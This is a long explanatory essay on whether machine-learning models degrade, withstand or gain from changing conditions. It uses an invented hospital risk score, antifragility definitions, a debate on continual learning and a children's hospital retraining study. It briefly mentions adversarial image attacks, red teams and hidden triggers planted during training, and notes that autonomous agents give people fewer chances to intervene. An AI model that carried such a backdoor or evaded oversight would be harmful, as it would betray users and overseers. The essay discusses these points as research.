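# Do machine-learning systems improve under shocks or fail when conditions change? Evidence and consequences for long-run reliability

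## What it means for a learning system to gain or lose from disorder

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A developer picks a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), gathers past cases with known outcomes, and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the function's outputs come close to those outcomes. This procedure is called training, and the function with its final weights is the model. The developer then tests the model and releases it. In most uses the weights never change again, and the model is called frozen. The world around it keeps changing, and researchers disagree about whether such systems lose from disorder, withstand it, or can even gain from it. They disagree partly about evidence and a good deal about words, because "system" and "improve"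 can each mean several things, and whether a claim is true often depends on which meaning is intended.

Developers can choose whether a system keeps learning after it enters service. In offline learning, training uses a fixed set of data and ends before the system enters service; in online learning, it continues on data that arrive during operation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars, covers only offline learning, as a pragmatic starting point. Freezing the weights ensures that the model in use is the one that passed the tests, but it also means the model cannot adapt when those tests go out of date.

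The example throughout is an invented hospital where nurses use a risk score to decide which patients to check first. The score comes from a model that uses a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day. Developers trained the model on three years of the hospital's records.

### How conditions change

Any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is a distribution shift. The kind that looks mildest is a change in the mix of inputs. For example, the hospital opens a ward for the elderly and the average patient is now twelve years older, but any given set of readings carries the same risk as before. The score may remain just as accurate if the training records included many old patients, but if they included few, the score is now used mostly on the kinds of patients it was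 trained on least.

The mix of outcomes can change too. In a bad influenza winter, the share of patients who deteriorate rises from 5% to 10%, but both those who deteriorate and those who stay well look the same as such patients did before. The frozen score still ranks patients as well as it did, but its percentages are now too low. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of deteriorating rise by a factor of (10/90) ÷ (5/95), or about 2.1, so a patient with a score of 20% has a true risk of about 35%, and a ward that acts at 30% would fail to act.

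Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. For example, a model trained on a hospital's old records might assign high risk to patients with high lactate. If doctors then start giving antibiotics early to anyone with a high reading, and most of these patients recover, the model will overstate their risk. Training on more of the old records would not have prevented this error, because the hospital collected them before the treatment changed.

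Noise is random error in the inputs, as when a loose sensor reports a pulse of 140 for a sleeping patient or a clerk leaves a field blank. Other inputs come from an adversary, someone who chooses them to get a particular output. A clinician who has learned that one entry reliably gets a patient into intensive care may begin to misstate it slightly. Random errors fall on the model's strong and weak points alike, but a person who searches for the weak points tends to find them, so adversarial inputs need separate treatment from noise. Real events usually mix several kinds of shift. An epidemic changes who comes in, how many get worse, what the doctors do and how carefully staff fill in the forms within a month.

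### Fragile, robust, resilient, antifragile

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, coined the word "antifragile" for things that benefit from shocks. In his contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), he complained that when people are asked for the opposite of "fragile", they answer "robust" or "unbreakable", which describe things that merely do not get worse.

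Suppose the risk score is right about 85% of patients in an ordinary week, and then a virus spreads through the wards. A robust score stays near 85% throughout the outbreak. No score is robust to every disturbance, so a claim of robustness must state the range it covers. A resilient score drops to 60% and then recovers to 85%. An antifragile score may also drop to 60%, but the outbreak causes it to improve to 88% afterwards. A fragile score loses disproportionately more accuracy as the disturbance grows; for example, a small outbreak lowers its accuracy by 2 points, and one twice as large lowers it by 30.

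The main difficulty is deciding whether a system gains because of disorder. *Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026), on the security of industrial control systems, separates survival from gain with the example of an ablative heat shield, which protects the craft by consuming itself and is no stronger after re-entry. The paper also adds a fifth state, "reliable", for systems that work well within a narrow range of familiar conditions. A new model with excellent test results and no history of trouble probably belongs there. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024), on managing road traffic, distinguishes antifragility from adaptiveness, which is a system's capacity to change itself so that it keeps functioning in varied environments. A risk score that corrects its percentages every night is adaptive, but it is antifragile only if a hard month leaves it better than an easy month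 would have.

### The shape of the response

Taleb's letter to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, describes fragility as an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor. On a plot of performance against stress, the curve for a fragile thing is concave, falling more and more steeply as stress increases. Antifragility corresponds to a convex curve, which bends the opposite way.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, explain the concave case with a coffee cup. One large knock harms the cup more than many small knocks that add up to the same force. They argue that this must be true of any fragile thing that still exists. Small shocks are far more common than large ones (Taleb and Douady put the number of tiny earthquakes at close to 8,000 a day), and if harm were proportional to the size of the shock, the small ones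 would together have destroyed the cup long ago.

The argument does not apply to a frozen model, because its weights do not wear out and a faulty reading does them no lasting damage. A model could lose accuracy in strict proportion to stress and still exist for years, so people have to measure how its accuracy changes with stress rather than infer it from the model's survival.

Taleb and Douady supply a simple way to measure it. Take a performance function f and a stress level p, move the stress up and down by the same amount Δ, and compute

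½ [ f(p + Δ) + f(p − Δ) ] − f(p).

A negative result means that variability hurts. In their illustration, a government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. The average of those two deficits is 312.5 billion, so a forecaster who predicts the average unemployment rate correctly still understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion.

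The same calculation applies to the hospital. Suppose stress is the number of missing laboratory values per patient, and the score's accuracy is 90% at stress 0, 85% at stress 2 and 50% at stress 4. If every day has stress 2, accuracy is 85%. If stress instead alternates daily between 0 and 4, its average is still 2, but average accuracy is (90 + 50) ÷ 2 = 70%. Variability alone lowers accuracy by 15 points. A validation study that reported accuracy only under average conditions would miss this loss.

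A different score might have accuracies of 90%, 50% and 40% at the same three levels. Alternation gives (90 + 40) ÷ 2 = 65%, against 50% at a steady 2, so the curve is convex and variability brings a gain of 15 points. Yet every added unit of stress still lowers accuracy. The gain arises because the first two missing values lower accuracy by 40 points and the next two by only 10, so a fixed total of missing values does less harm when they are bunched together. That may be useful to a laboratory manager, but it is hardly what people mean by a system that improves under shocks.

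Taleb and Douady use convexity to detect antifragility, but they define antifragility separately. Their definition requires that losses have limited sensitivity to disorder and that gains grow with disorder. Even so, the 90-50-40 score arguably meets both conditions, because a calm day gains 40 points relative to a steady stress of 2, while a hard day loses only 10. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022), which applies the idea to doses in cancer treatment, refers to "local beneficial convex responses", perhaps including the word "beneficial" to exclude such cases.

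More fundamentally, the curve describes performance during stress and does not compare the system before and after. A frozen model could in principle have a convex curve that rises with stress, even though the model has not changed. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), which applies the idea to teams of language-model agents, therefore claims only that a curve can be compatible with later antifragile adaptation.

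Flowerday and colleagues make the same objection and add a second requirement, which they call post-disruption gain:

G = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s).

Here θ is the original configuration of the system, s is a disturbance, U is performance, and Φ is the adaptation that followed exposure. G is the adapted system's performance minus the original's under the same disturbance. In their worked example, the original performs at 1 − 0.3ε² for a disturbance ε between −0.5 and 0.5, which averages 0.975, compared with 1 when undisturbed. After adaptation it performs at 1 + 0.2ε², which averages about 1.017. The gain is 0.5ε², which is positive for every disturbance other than zero. They call a system antifragile only if it has both this gain and the convex response.

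A before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the disturbance caused the improvement or merely preceded it. Flowerday and colleagues analyse recordings from an industrial-control test rig in which the average deviation from normal operation tended to shrink over successive attacks (rank correlation −0.688). They rightly decline to treat this as proof of adaptive gain, because the later attacks may have been milder.

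### Improvement over time

Another approach measures performance over time. In learning theory, regret is the gap between what a decision-maker achieved and what the best available decision would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the best possible score would have flagged 90 of every 100 patients who went on to deteriorate, and the hospital's score flagged 70, the regret is 20. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) distinguishes static regret, which compares performance with a single fixed decision throughout, from dynamic regret, which allows the decision used for comparison to change from period to period. Dynamic regret is the fairer measure when the best decision keeps changing.

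As part of a wider case about AI safety, Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, call a system antifragile if its average dynamic regret falls as time passes, apart from random fluctuation, and fragile if it rises. With Δ(t) for the gap in period t, the average after T periods is

R(T) = [ Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ] ÷ T.

Suppose the hospital's gaps over four quarters are 20, 15, 10 and 5. The running averages are 20, 17.5, 15 and 12.5, so the system counts as antifragile. But the formula has no term for the amount of shock. Perhaps there was none, and the hospital just gathered more records and retrained every quarter. A system qualifies even if it would have improved equally fast in calm conditions, or if the shocks held it back. If a quiet year would have produced gaps of 20, 10, 5 and 2, the disorder did harm, yet the system still counts as antifragile.

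The measure has two smaller problems. A running average can hide late failures, because it keeps falling as long as the newest gap is below the average so far. If the fifth quarter's gap is 12, more than double the fourth's, R still falls from 12.5 to 12.4. Regret is also relative to what was achievable. If a chaotic year lowers the best possible result from 90 to 70, and the hospital's own result from 70 to 65, regret falls from 20 to 5 even though the nurses miss more patients than before.

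Jin's earlier definition does include a term for disorder. It requires dynamic regret to be a strictly concave function of the environment's variability, so that regret grows less than proportionally. If regret equals the square root of variability, for example, it doubles from 10 to 20 when variability quadruples from 100 to 400. The definition therefore has the same flaw as the 90-50-40 score, because a system can meet it while disorder still harms the system, only at a slowing rate. Even this modest target may be out of reach in general. Jin acknowledges proofs that no algorithm can achieve it when changes are unpredictable enough, but replies that those proofs assume the worst case and that real environments often have structure a learner could exploit.

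### The exposure test

The convexity calculation compares one pattern of stress with another, and regret compares a system with an ideal. Neither compares the system with the same system without the shock, which is the comparison needed to show that it gained or lost because of the shock.

So take two identical copies of the system. Let one meet the shock. Let the other pass the same length of time in ordinary conditions, with the same schedule of updates and the same volume of data. Afterwards, put both through disturbances that neither has met, and subtract:

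E = average performance of the exposed copy − average performance of the sheltered copy.

If E is reliably above zero, the shock made the system better at handling disorder. If E is zero, any improvement would have happened without the shock. If E is negative, the shock did lasting damage. We call this comparison the exposure test.

In the hospital example, both copies of the score start in January. One goes through the influenza winter, and the other trains on records from a quiet winter. In June, both have to use results from a batch of faulty blood analysers. If the exposed copy is right for 78% of patients and the sheltered copy for 74%, E is 4 points. If both are right for 78%, E is zero, and the epidemic improved the score no more than a quiet winter would have.

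The later disturbances have to be new to both copies, because otherwise the exposed copy may have only stored the answer to one problem. Protection against a repeat is useful, but it only repairs a known fault. Flowerday and colleagues set a similar condition, that the adaptation must not fit only the episode that prompted it, though they retest within the same class of stress. How new the disturbances must be is a matter of judgement. A second influenza winter with another strain differs much less from the first than a ransomware attack does, so any claim of antifragility should name the kind of disturbance it covers.

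A claim that a system gains or loses from disorder should also state how strong the disorder was. *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction* (2018) reports simulations of Boolean networks, which are networks of on-off switches that set one another's states. In these simulations, moderate perturbation produced more antifragility than very small or very large perturbation. Such networks are very different from a learning system used in a hospital, but the result is a reason to test at more than one strength of perturbation.

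A positive E does not guarantee that the exposed copy is better overall. That copy could gain 4 points on faulty analysers but lose 6 on ordinary patients, so both copies also need a score for normal days. E excludes the harm done during the epidemic, so a system's users may still wish the shock had never happened even if the system passes the exposure test.

Antifragility scores that leave out the sheltered copy can give odd results. *RESMETRIC* (2025) calculated antifragility for four systems from the dips in their performance. The offline system scored highest, and a self-adaptive system with better overall performance scored lowest. Another method of finding dips found only one for that self-adaptive system, which made the score impossible to calculate. The likely reason is that a system whose performance rarely dips has few chances to show improvement by this measure.

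### What counts as the system

The exposure test requires a decision about what to copy, and there are three reasonable places to draw the line.

The narrowest boundary includes only the model. If the weights stay frozen, both copies hold the same weights in June as in January, so E must be zero whatever happened in between. A frozen model can be robust or fragile, but it cannot be antifragile. It can look resilient because its accuracy returns to 85% after the epidemic, but this happens because the patients again resemble those in its training data. Disorder during training is different because the weights are still changing. The comparison is then between a model trained with the disorder and one trained without it.

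A wider boundary includes the model and the updates it receives without a person approving each one: scheduled retraining, rules that adjust the weights from incoming data, or a stored memory that software feeds back to the model. E can now be positive or negative, and it is comparatively easy to measure. Flowerday and colleagues observe that engineers of physical plants usually have only one system to measure, unless they own a simulated twin or can reverse their changes. By contrast, a file of weights and an update script can be copied exactly, using some storage and computing time. A claim of antifragility at this boundary should therefore normally include a comparison with the sheltered copy.

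The widest boundary adds the maintainers, who notice failures, label new cases, and retrain, test and re-release the model. Jin and Lee's definition belongs here because the part of their formula that changes over time is a community's picture of the world, and regret falls as the community revises that picture. This improvement can be real even if each released model breaks as easily as the last. Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that large general-purpose models adapt to new tasks largely through prompts, further training and retrieved documents, all of which somebody has to choose, so the human has been "moved, not removed". Nobody can copy a hospital together with its staff, so evidence at this boundary has to come from similar organisations or from one organisation over time, and it has the same weakness as the regret definition.

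Engineers sometimes distinguish robustness from resilience by whether they are describing a component or the whole system. Delseny and colleagues call a machine-learning component robust if it keeps working on inputs somewhat outside its normal range. They call a system resilient if, when the component fails, other mechanisms, such as a monitor or a second model of a different design, stop the failure from spreading. This definition of resilience doesn't require performance to return to an earlier level, so a "resilient" aircraft system may have little in common with a "resilient" risk score.

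A system defined by a wide boundary can also gain because parts inside it lose. Taleb and Douady give natural selection as an example of something strongly antifragile. A more volatile environment favours robust species and eliminates those whose advantage depended on particular conditions, so the process benefits from volatility that destroys some of the species within it. A hospital group that tries out many risk scores, discards those that fail in an epidemic and keeps the rest works the same way. Its stock of scores may improve with every outbreak, but the patients whom the discarded scores misjudged will have been harmed.

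## Four positions on whether learning systems are fragile

Researchers who call learning systems fragile usually mean the frozen model. Those who say systems gain from failure usually mean the model together with its maintainers, or a self-teaching system that is still largely a proposal. The two groups also disagree about facts, such as how much broad training helps and whether repairing one failure prevents the next.

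### Deployed models are fragile because people do their learning for them

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI models "learn essentially nothing" once they are in use. When conditions change, engineers have to collect new data, choose a training procedure and build a new model. Dupoux and colleagues therefore describe the learning as "outsourced" to the engineers. They contrast this with a toddler who, given a new toy, may experiment with it, copy another child or follow an adult's instructions, and can switch between these without help.

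Developers usually respond to errors on unfamiliar inputs by gathering more data. Dupoux and colleagues think this cannot be enough, because real life always produces cases that no data set contains and keeps changing. More data does help with rare cases, though. Suppose one patient in 50,000 has a dangerous reaction to a common drug, and the hospital admits 10,000 patients a year. The three years of records behind the risk score would contain 0.6 such patients on average, with a 55% chance of containing none. The pooled records of twenty such hospitals would contain about 12. Larger data sets will still miss some rarer conditions, but each enlargement helps. Change is a harder problem, because no quantity of old records shows how patients will respond to a treatment that doctors introduce next year.

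Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to reach a goal), gives a deeper reason. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, describe their "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any system that acts in it, so every model is a rough approximation. The best approximation fits the part of the world where the system is working now, and it needs refitting when the system's circumstances change. On this argument, even unlimited data would not make a frozen model safe, because the model lacks the capacity to capture the whole world. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do so by watching their feet.

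These arguments concern the frozen model, which cannot gain from a shock, but they don't establish how quickly it loses accuracy. A clinical score may stay accurate for years if it is used on the same kinds of patients under the same treatments. Dupoux and colleagues are also cautious, writing only that the inability to learn may explain some of the difficulty of using AI systems in real life.

Their remedy is a design with three parts. One part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller monitors signals such as prediction error and determines what the other two learn and when, a job engineers now do. They call the design a blueprint that needs substantial further work. They would hard-wire the controller's rules, as they think evolution did in animals, so part of the system would stay fixed. If those rules didn't suit the conditions the system met, people would presumably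 have to step in again.

### Broad training leaves little that is unfamiliar

An input is unfamiliar only relative to a model's training data. A new ward for the elderly is a distribution shift for a risk score trained at one hospital, but probably not for one trained on records from a thousand hospitals in forty countries. Supporters of broad training argue that if developers train a large enough model on enough of the world's text, images and records, few situations will be truly new to it.

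Users can put information that is still new to a model into its input. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model can pick up a task from its input text, with no change to its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that several companies now offer models that accept one to two million tokens (word fragments) at once, and equates two million tokens with about 25 novels. Software can also fetch documents from a database and add them to the input. A hospital could give such a model a new treatment guideline and get answers that follow it the same day.

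Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, states the most confident version of this position. He considers continual learning, or learning from a stream of new data while keeping earlier abilities, a distraction for researchers. He thinks "all we need to do is keep scaling systems", and something indistinguishable from human learning will follow.

For the frozen model, this is only a claim of robustness. If the model is also given stored documents as input, those documents can be updated, but somebody still has to notice what is new in the world and write it down. If doctors gradually start treating high lactate earlier, without any formal decision, there is no new guideline to add to the store.

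How much broad training helps depends on how well models generalise, or handle cases unlike their training examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a model needs examples close to each situation it will meet, and there are far too many situations to cover. Dupoux and colleagues call broad training followed by specialised training a good first step, but say it takes a lot of human work and comes with no guarantee. Sutton objects that the internet is finite and that synthetic data, which programs generate, can depict only a small and partly wrong world.

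Sonya Huang, one of Sutton's interviewers, responded with the example of self-driving cars. She said many of the newer companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust the result for real roads, and that this has worked well. Javed replied that engineers must have found where the simulation differed from the road and corrected it, probably several times. Both accept that the cars improved, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from the breadth of the training or from the engineers who kept extending it. Testing the finished model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

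### Model and maintainers together gain from each failure

Many developers keep retraining and updating a model after release as failures come in. Each failure supplies an example, of a kind the original data lacked, from the conditions in which the model is used. The benefit grows with wider use. Suppose a fault shows up once in twenty years at any one hospital. Across a thousand hospitals that use the same model, it shows up about 50 times a year, and one correction protects all of them. The drawback is that all thousand have the fault until the correction arrives.

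Javed gives a second-hand account of how Cursor, a code-editor company, updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. As he understands it, the company gathers data from thousands or even millions of users and then makes one update to the weights. Javed is working on a rival approach, but he accepts this as continual learning. He objects that it is inefficient and that a single programmer cannot teach a personal copy of the model anything.

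But collecting data in batches has advantages. Javed himself says that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it learned before, and that companies use large batches to avoid this. The delay also gives people time to inspect the data. Transformer points out that if a model changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably erase much of its original training.

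Jin and Lee list several organised versions of this loop. In Adversarial NLI, a benchmark for language understanding, people wrote examples to defeat the current model, and developers trained on those examples, then repeated the process. Companies also run "red teams", whose members attack a model before outsiders do. Jin and Lee count these as only partial forms of antifragility because developers fix weaknesses one by one after somebody finds them, and new weaknesses may appear faster than any such cycle can fix them.

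That objection compares the rate at which faults appear with the rate at which the team can repair them. If five new faults appear each month and the team can repair four, the backlog grows by 12 a year. But if each repair also prevents some related faults, fewer than five will appear in later months, and the same team may catch up. The case for maintenance therefore depends on whether repairs also prevent faults that nobody has seen yet, as the exposure test would require.

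Dupoux and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since people are doing the learning. They see this reliance on people as the weakness of current AI, but a developer who ships corrections every week may see it as the normal way to improve a system.

### Systems could gain without maintainers

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect a shift to agents (systems that act to reach a goal) that keep learning from the results of their own actions for as long as they are in use. The feedback would come mostly from measurements of the world instead of from people who judge an action before seeing its consequences. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Silver and Sutton think relying on human judgement limits how good an agent can become, because raters will not reward a strategy whose merits they cannot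 see.

Silver and Sutton also present learning from experience as a safety benefit. They argue that a fixed system can become badly suited to its environment when hardware fails, a pandemic begins or a scientific discovery sets off rapid technical change. An agent that learns from experience could work around the broken part or adjust to the new circumstances. It could also change its behaviour when people show concern or distress. Users would keep some control because they could give feedback on the reward itself and gradually correct a badly chosen goal. Silver and Sutton admit that perfect alignment with what people want is not guaranteed, that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that such systems may be harder to interpret.

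Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof learned impressively from experience, but the rules of proof never changed and the checker was always right. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not move from simulation to open-ended reality.

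A hospital would provide much less reliable feedback. Suppose it updates its risk score using patient outcomes, and nurses give extra care to every patient with a high score. Many of those patients recover, so the records show good outcomes after high scores, and a naive update would lower the scores of the patients who most need attention. An agent could perhaps learn to allow for this, but not from the recorded outcomes alone.

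Jin and Lee want systems that do more than adapt. Their ideal system would face new stresses in a safe setting, such as a simulation or an isolated test ward, and use each failure to widen the range of conditions it can handle. They hope for continuous and possibly automated learning, but their definition of regret includes the maintainers, so it fits the maintenance loop better than a machine that improves alone. They concede that designing methods that reliably reduce the risk of catastrophe is an open problem.

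### Are catastrophic surprises inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue for antifragile methods on the grounds that catastrophic failures, which they call black swans, are inevitable in complex AI systems. The mathematics they offer as support proves a much weaker claim.

They model the world as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward for each action. The builders of a system have a picture of that world, which may get the probabilities or rewards wrong, and they choose the policy (the rule for acting) that looks best in the picture. The "robustness gap" is what this choice costs in the real world:

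Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†).

V is the real value of a policy, π\* is the policy that is truly best, and π† is the one that looks best to the builders. A black swan is a large gap in value between π\* and π†. Jin and Lee state that no gap can arise in a world with only two states or a single step, but that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some misperception would make the chosen policy catastrophically bad. They conclude that black swans are inevitable wherever severe, improbable outcomes exist.

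The conclusion does not follow. One can draw a false map of any city that sends a driver into the river, but that is no evidence about the map a particular driver has. The theorem is also too strong as worded, because if every action in every state earns the same reward, no misperception can reduce the reward, however many states there are.

Jin and Lee adapted the theorem from a much weaker one in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024). The earlier version shows only that, with three states and two steps, there are some probabilities and rewards for which a distorted picture leads to a different best policy. Lee, Park and colleagues give the example of an insurance decision with three states. A person has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 15. Going without insurance costs 10 on average, so insurance is worse by this measure, but a standard model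 of how people misjudge risk predicts that most would buy it. The misperception makes people too careful and costs them 5 on average.

Jin and Lee also derive a lower limit for the gap. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two rules for acting on the risk score. In a simulation built from old records, rule A gives the correct decision for 92 of every 100 patients and rule B for 90, so the hospital picks A. In reality, A is correct for only 72, because the simulation left out an interaction between drugs, and B is correct for 89. The simulation overestimated A by 20 and B by 1, and it rated A 2 higher than B. The gap must then be at least 20 − (1 + 2) = 17, which is the true difference between 89 and 72. The algebra is right, but it assumes the error of 20, and Jin and Lee justify that assumption by citing the theorem that such an error can be constructed.

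Jin and Lee's historical evidence is better. Researchers learned that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that altered physical objects could too, and then that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger during training. Jin and Lee report that people in the field thought each attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it. This record is a good reason to expect more surprises, at least where adversaries are searching for them. Jin and Lee also argue that because AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, some of them must be wrong. That is true, but those who are wrong may be too cautious, or may have no say in how a given system works.

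To be sound, the claim must include the yearly chance of a catastrophe that the builders have not foreseen. If that chance is 10%, independently of other years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65% over ten years and 96% over thirty. If it is 0.1%, the figures are 1% and 3%. A hospital cannot find out which rate applies to it by counting states and steps.

Two practical points still hold. If builders assume an event is impossible, further tuning on data that fit that assumption will not correct them. Lee and colleagues also stress that dangerous surprises can happen in an unchanging world, when people misjudge a risk that was always there. A hospital that monitors only for distribution shift would miss those surprises.

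### The dispute over continual learning

The best-known public argument in this area began with usefulness more than reliability. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models to help produce the Dwarkesh Podcast. He found it hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of the models, and thought large companies had the same trouble. He called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

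Transformer reports several responses to Patel's view. Sutskever agreed with it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

Patel sharpened his view in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he noted that companies were paying to train models specifically to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. A company might reasonably pay for such training in the meantime, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. In a passage from the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he also predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026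 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Since "satisfying" has no agreed test, Patel and Douglas could both turn out to be right.

In their 2026 interview, Sutton and Javed agree with Patel that something important is missing, but are more optimistic about adding it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the right algorithm and hopes to have much better methods within a couple of years. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. Both men have a company to promote, as do Amodei and Douglas.

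Partial solutions make the question harder to settle. Transformer describes Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module updates its own weights after surprising inputs while the main model stays frozen. Whether such a system "learns continually" depends on which of the two parts one means.

A complete solution would not settle whether learning systems are fragile, because a model that can change in use can also get worse. Failure to find a solution would not show that frozen models are fragile either. Patel complained that the models did not get better at his work, but such models could still do a fixed job equally well for years.

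### Where the positions part

Evidence could settle, or at least narrow, six points of disagreement.

1. How much accuracy does a frozen model lose in each year of use? If most lose little, the diagnosis of Dupoux and colleagues is true of how models learn but matters less for reliability. Sudden losses would be worse than gradual ones of the same average size, because maintainers would have less warning.

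2. Does broad training protect a model against conditions that arose after its training ended? Good results on unusual but old data would not be enough, since the training data may have contained something similar.

3. When developers deliberately train on disorder, does the model become stronger only against the kinds they chose, or also against others?

4. Can a system that updates itself, through its weights or a stored memory, outperform both a frozen copy and a copy that people retrain? It would have to do so over a long period and keep its earlier abilities. Silver and Sutton's case needs a yes here, in a setting less orderly than mathematics.

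5. After an organisation repairs a failure, do new kinds of failure become rarer, or does only the repaired kind stop? A falling total is weak evidence if the system's use or its environment has also changed.

6. How much human work keeps performance steady, and does the amount fall as a system matures? Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can support a great deal of autonomous learning. If the work stays constant or grows, the system's reliability depends on whether someone goes on paying for it.

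## How much does an unchanged model lose as the world changes?

A model with fixed weights loses accuracy only when its inputs change or when the outcomes that follow those inputs change. To measure that loss, researchers need years of dated records and a model that has stayed the same throughout. Much of the evidence is medical because hospitals keep such records.

### Five years at a children's hospital

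In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records of 409,307 emergency department visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model estimates, when a nurse first assesses a child, the chance that the hospital will admit the child. Its inputs include the child's age, arrival time, urgency category, complaint, earlier visits and the nurse's notes. The researchers built the model on the first year of records, then stepped through the other five years in order, as if the model were in service. They left one copy unchanged, retrained nine others at fixed intervals ranging from one week to three years, and tested each copy only on visits later than its training data.

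They scored the copies in two ways. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was admitted had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who went home. Bed error measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. The hospital would forecast a day's demand for beds by adding up the probabilities of admission for all the children who came in. Three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds, so if two of them need a bed, the error is 0.8. The published measure is the average size of these errors, regardless of direction.

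Between the second half of 2019 and the first half of 2024, the frozen copy's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, while its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. By then the hospital was admitting about 38 children a day, so the error was more than a quarter of the beds it needed. The AUROC of the copy retrained weekly fell from 0.851 to 0.838, while its bed error shrank from 2.47 to 1.78.

The bed errors look too small to be daily errors. Even with perfect probabilities, the number of admissions varies by chance. The weekly copy's average squared error per child was 0.113, which with 187 children a day implies a chance error of about 3.7 beds, unless admissions on the same day offset one another. Perhaps high and low forecasts within a week cancelled out in the calculation. The comparison between copies still holds because all of them were measured the same way, but the error on an ordinary day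 is probably larger than two beds.

### Why the probabilities failed before the ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A frozen model's predicted risks can be too low while it still ranks patients as well as before, as in the influenza winter, and its AUROC does not fall.

The error in the bed forecast behaves differently because errors in individual children's predictions add up when they are in the same direction. About 184 children a day came to the department in early 2024. If the model underestimates each child's chance of needing a bed by an average of just under 6 percentage points, which would be hard to notice for any single child, the day's forecast is 10.6 beds too low.

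The overall admission rate rose only from 19.7% in 2019 to 20.9% in early 2024, which accounts for about two of those beds. Williams and colleagues found that the most damaging changes were in how admission related to the model's inputs (concept drift), specifically the urgency category, the complaint, repeat visits and where in the department staff placed the child. The frozen model increasingly underestimated the children it already rated as high-risk.

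The researchers also trained a separate classifier to tell visits in 2022–2024 from visits in the first year, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. This shows that the records had changed a great deal, but not that the change was harmful, because a classifier can date a record from something as trivial as a new complaint code. The rise in bed error is better evidence of harm.

### How often to retrain

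The averages over the five simulated years were as follows.

| Retraining interval | AUROC | Mean bed error | Median bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| One month | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Two months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| One year | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
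| Two years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
| Three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

The copy with a three-year interval ranked children as well as the weekly copy did, but its bed error was more than twice as large. A hospital that monitored only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the difference.

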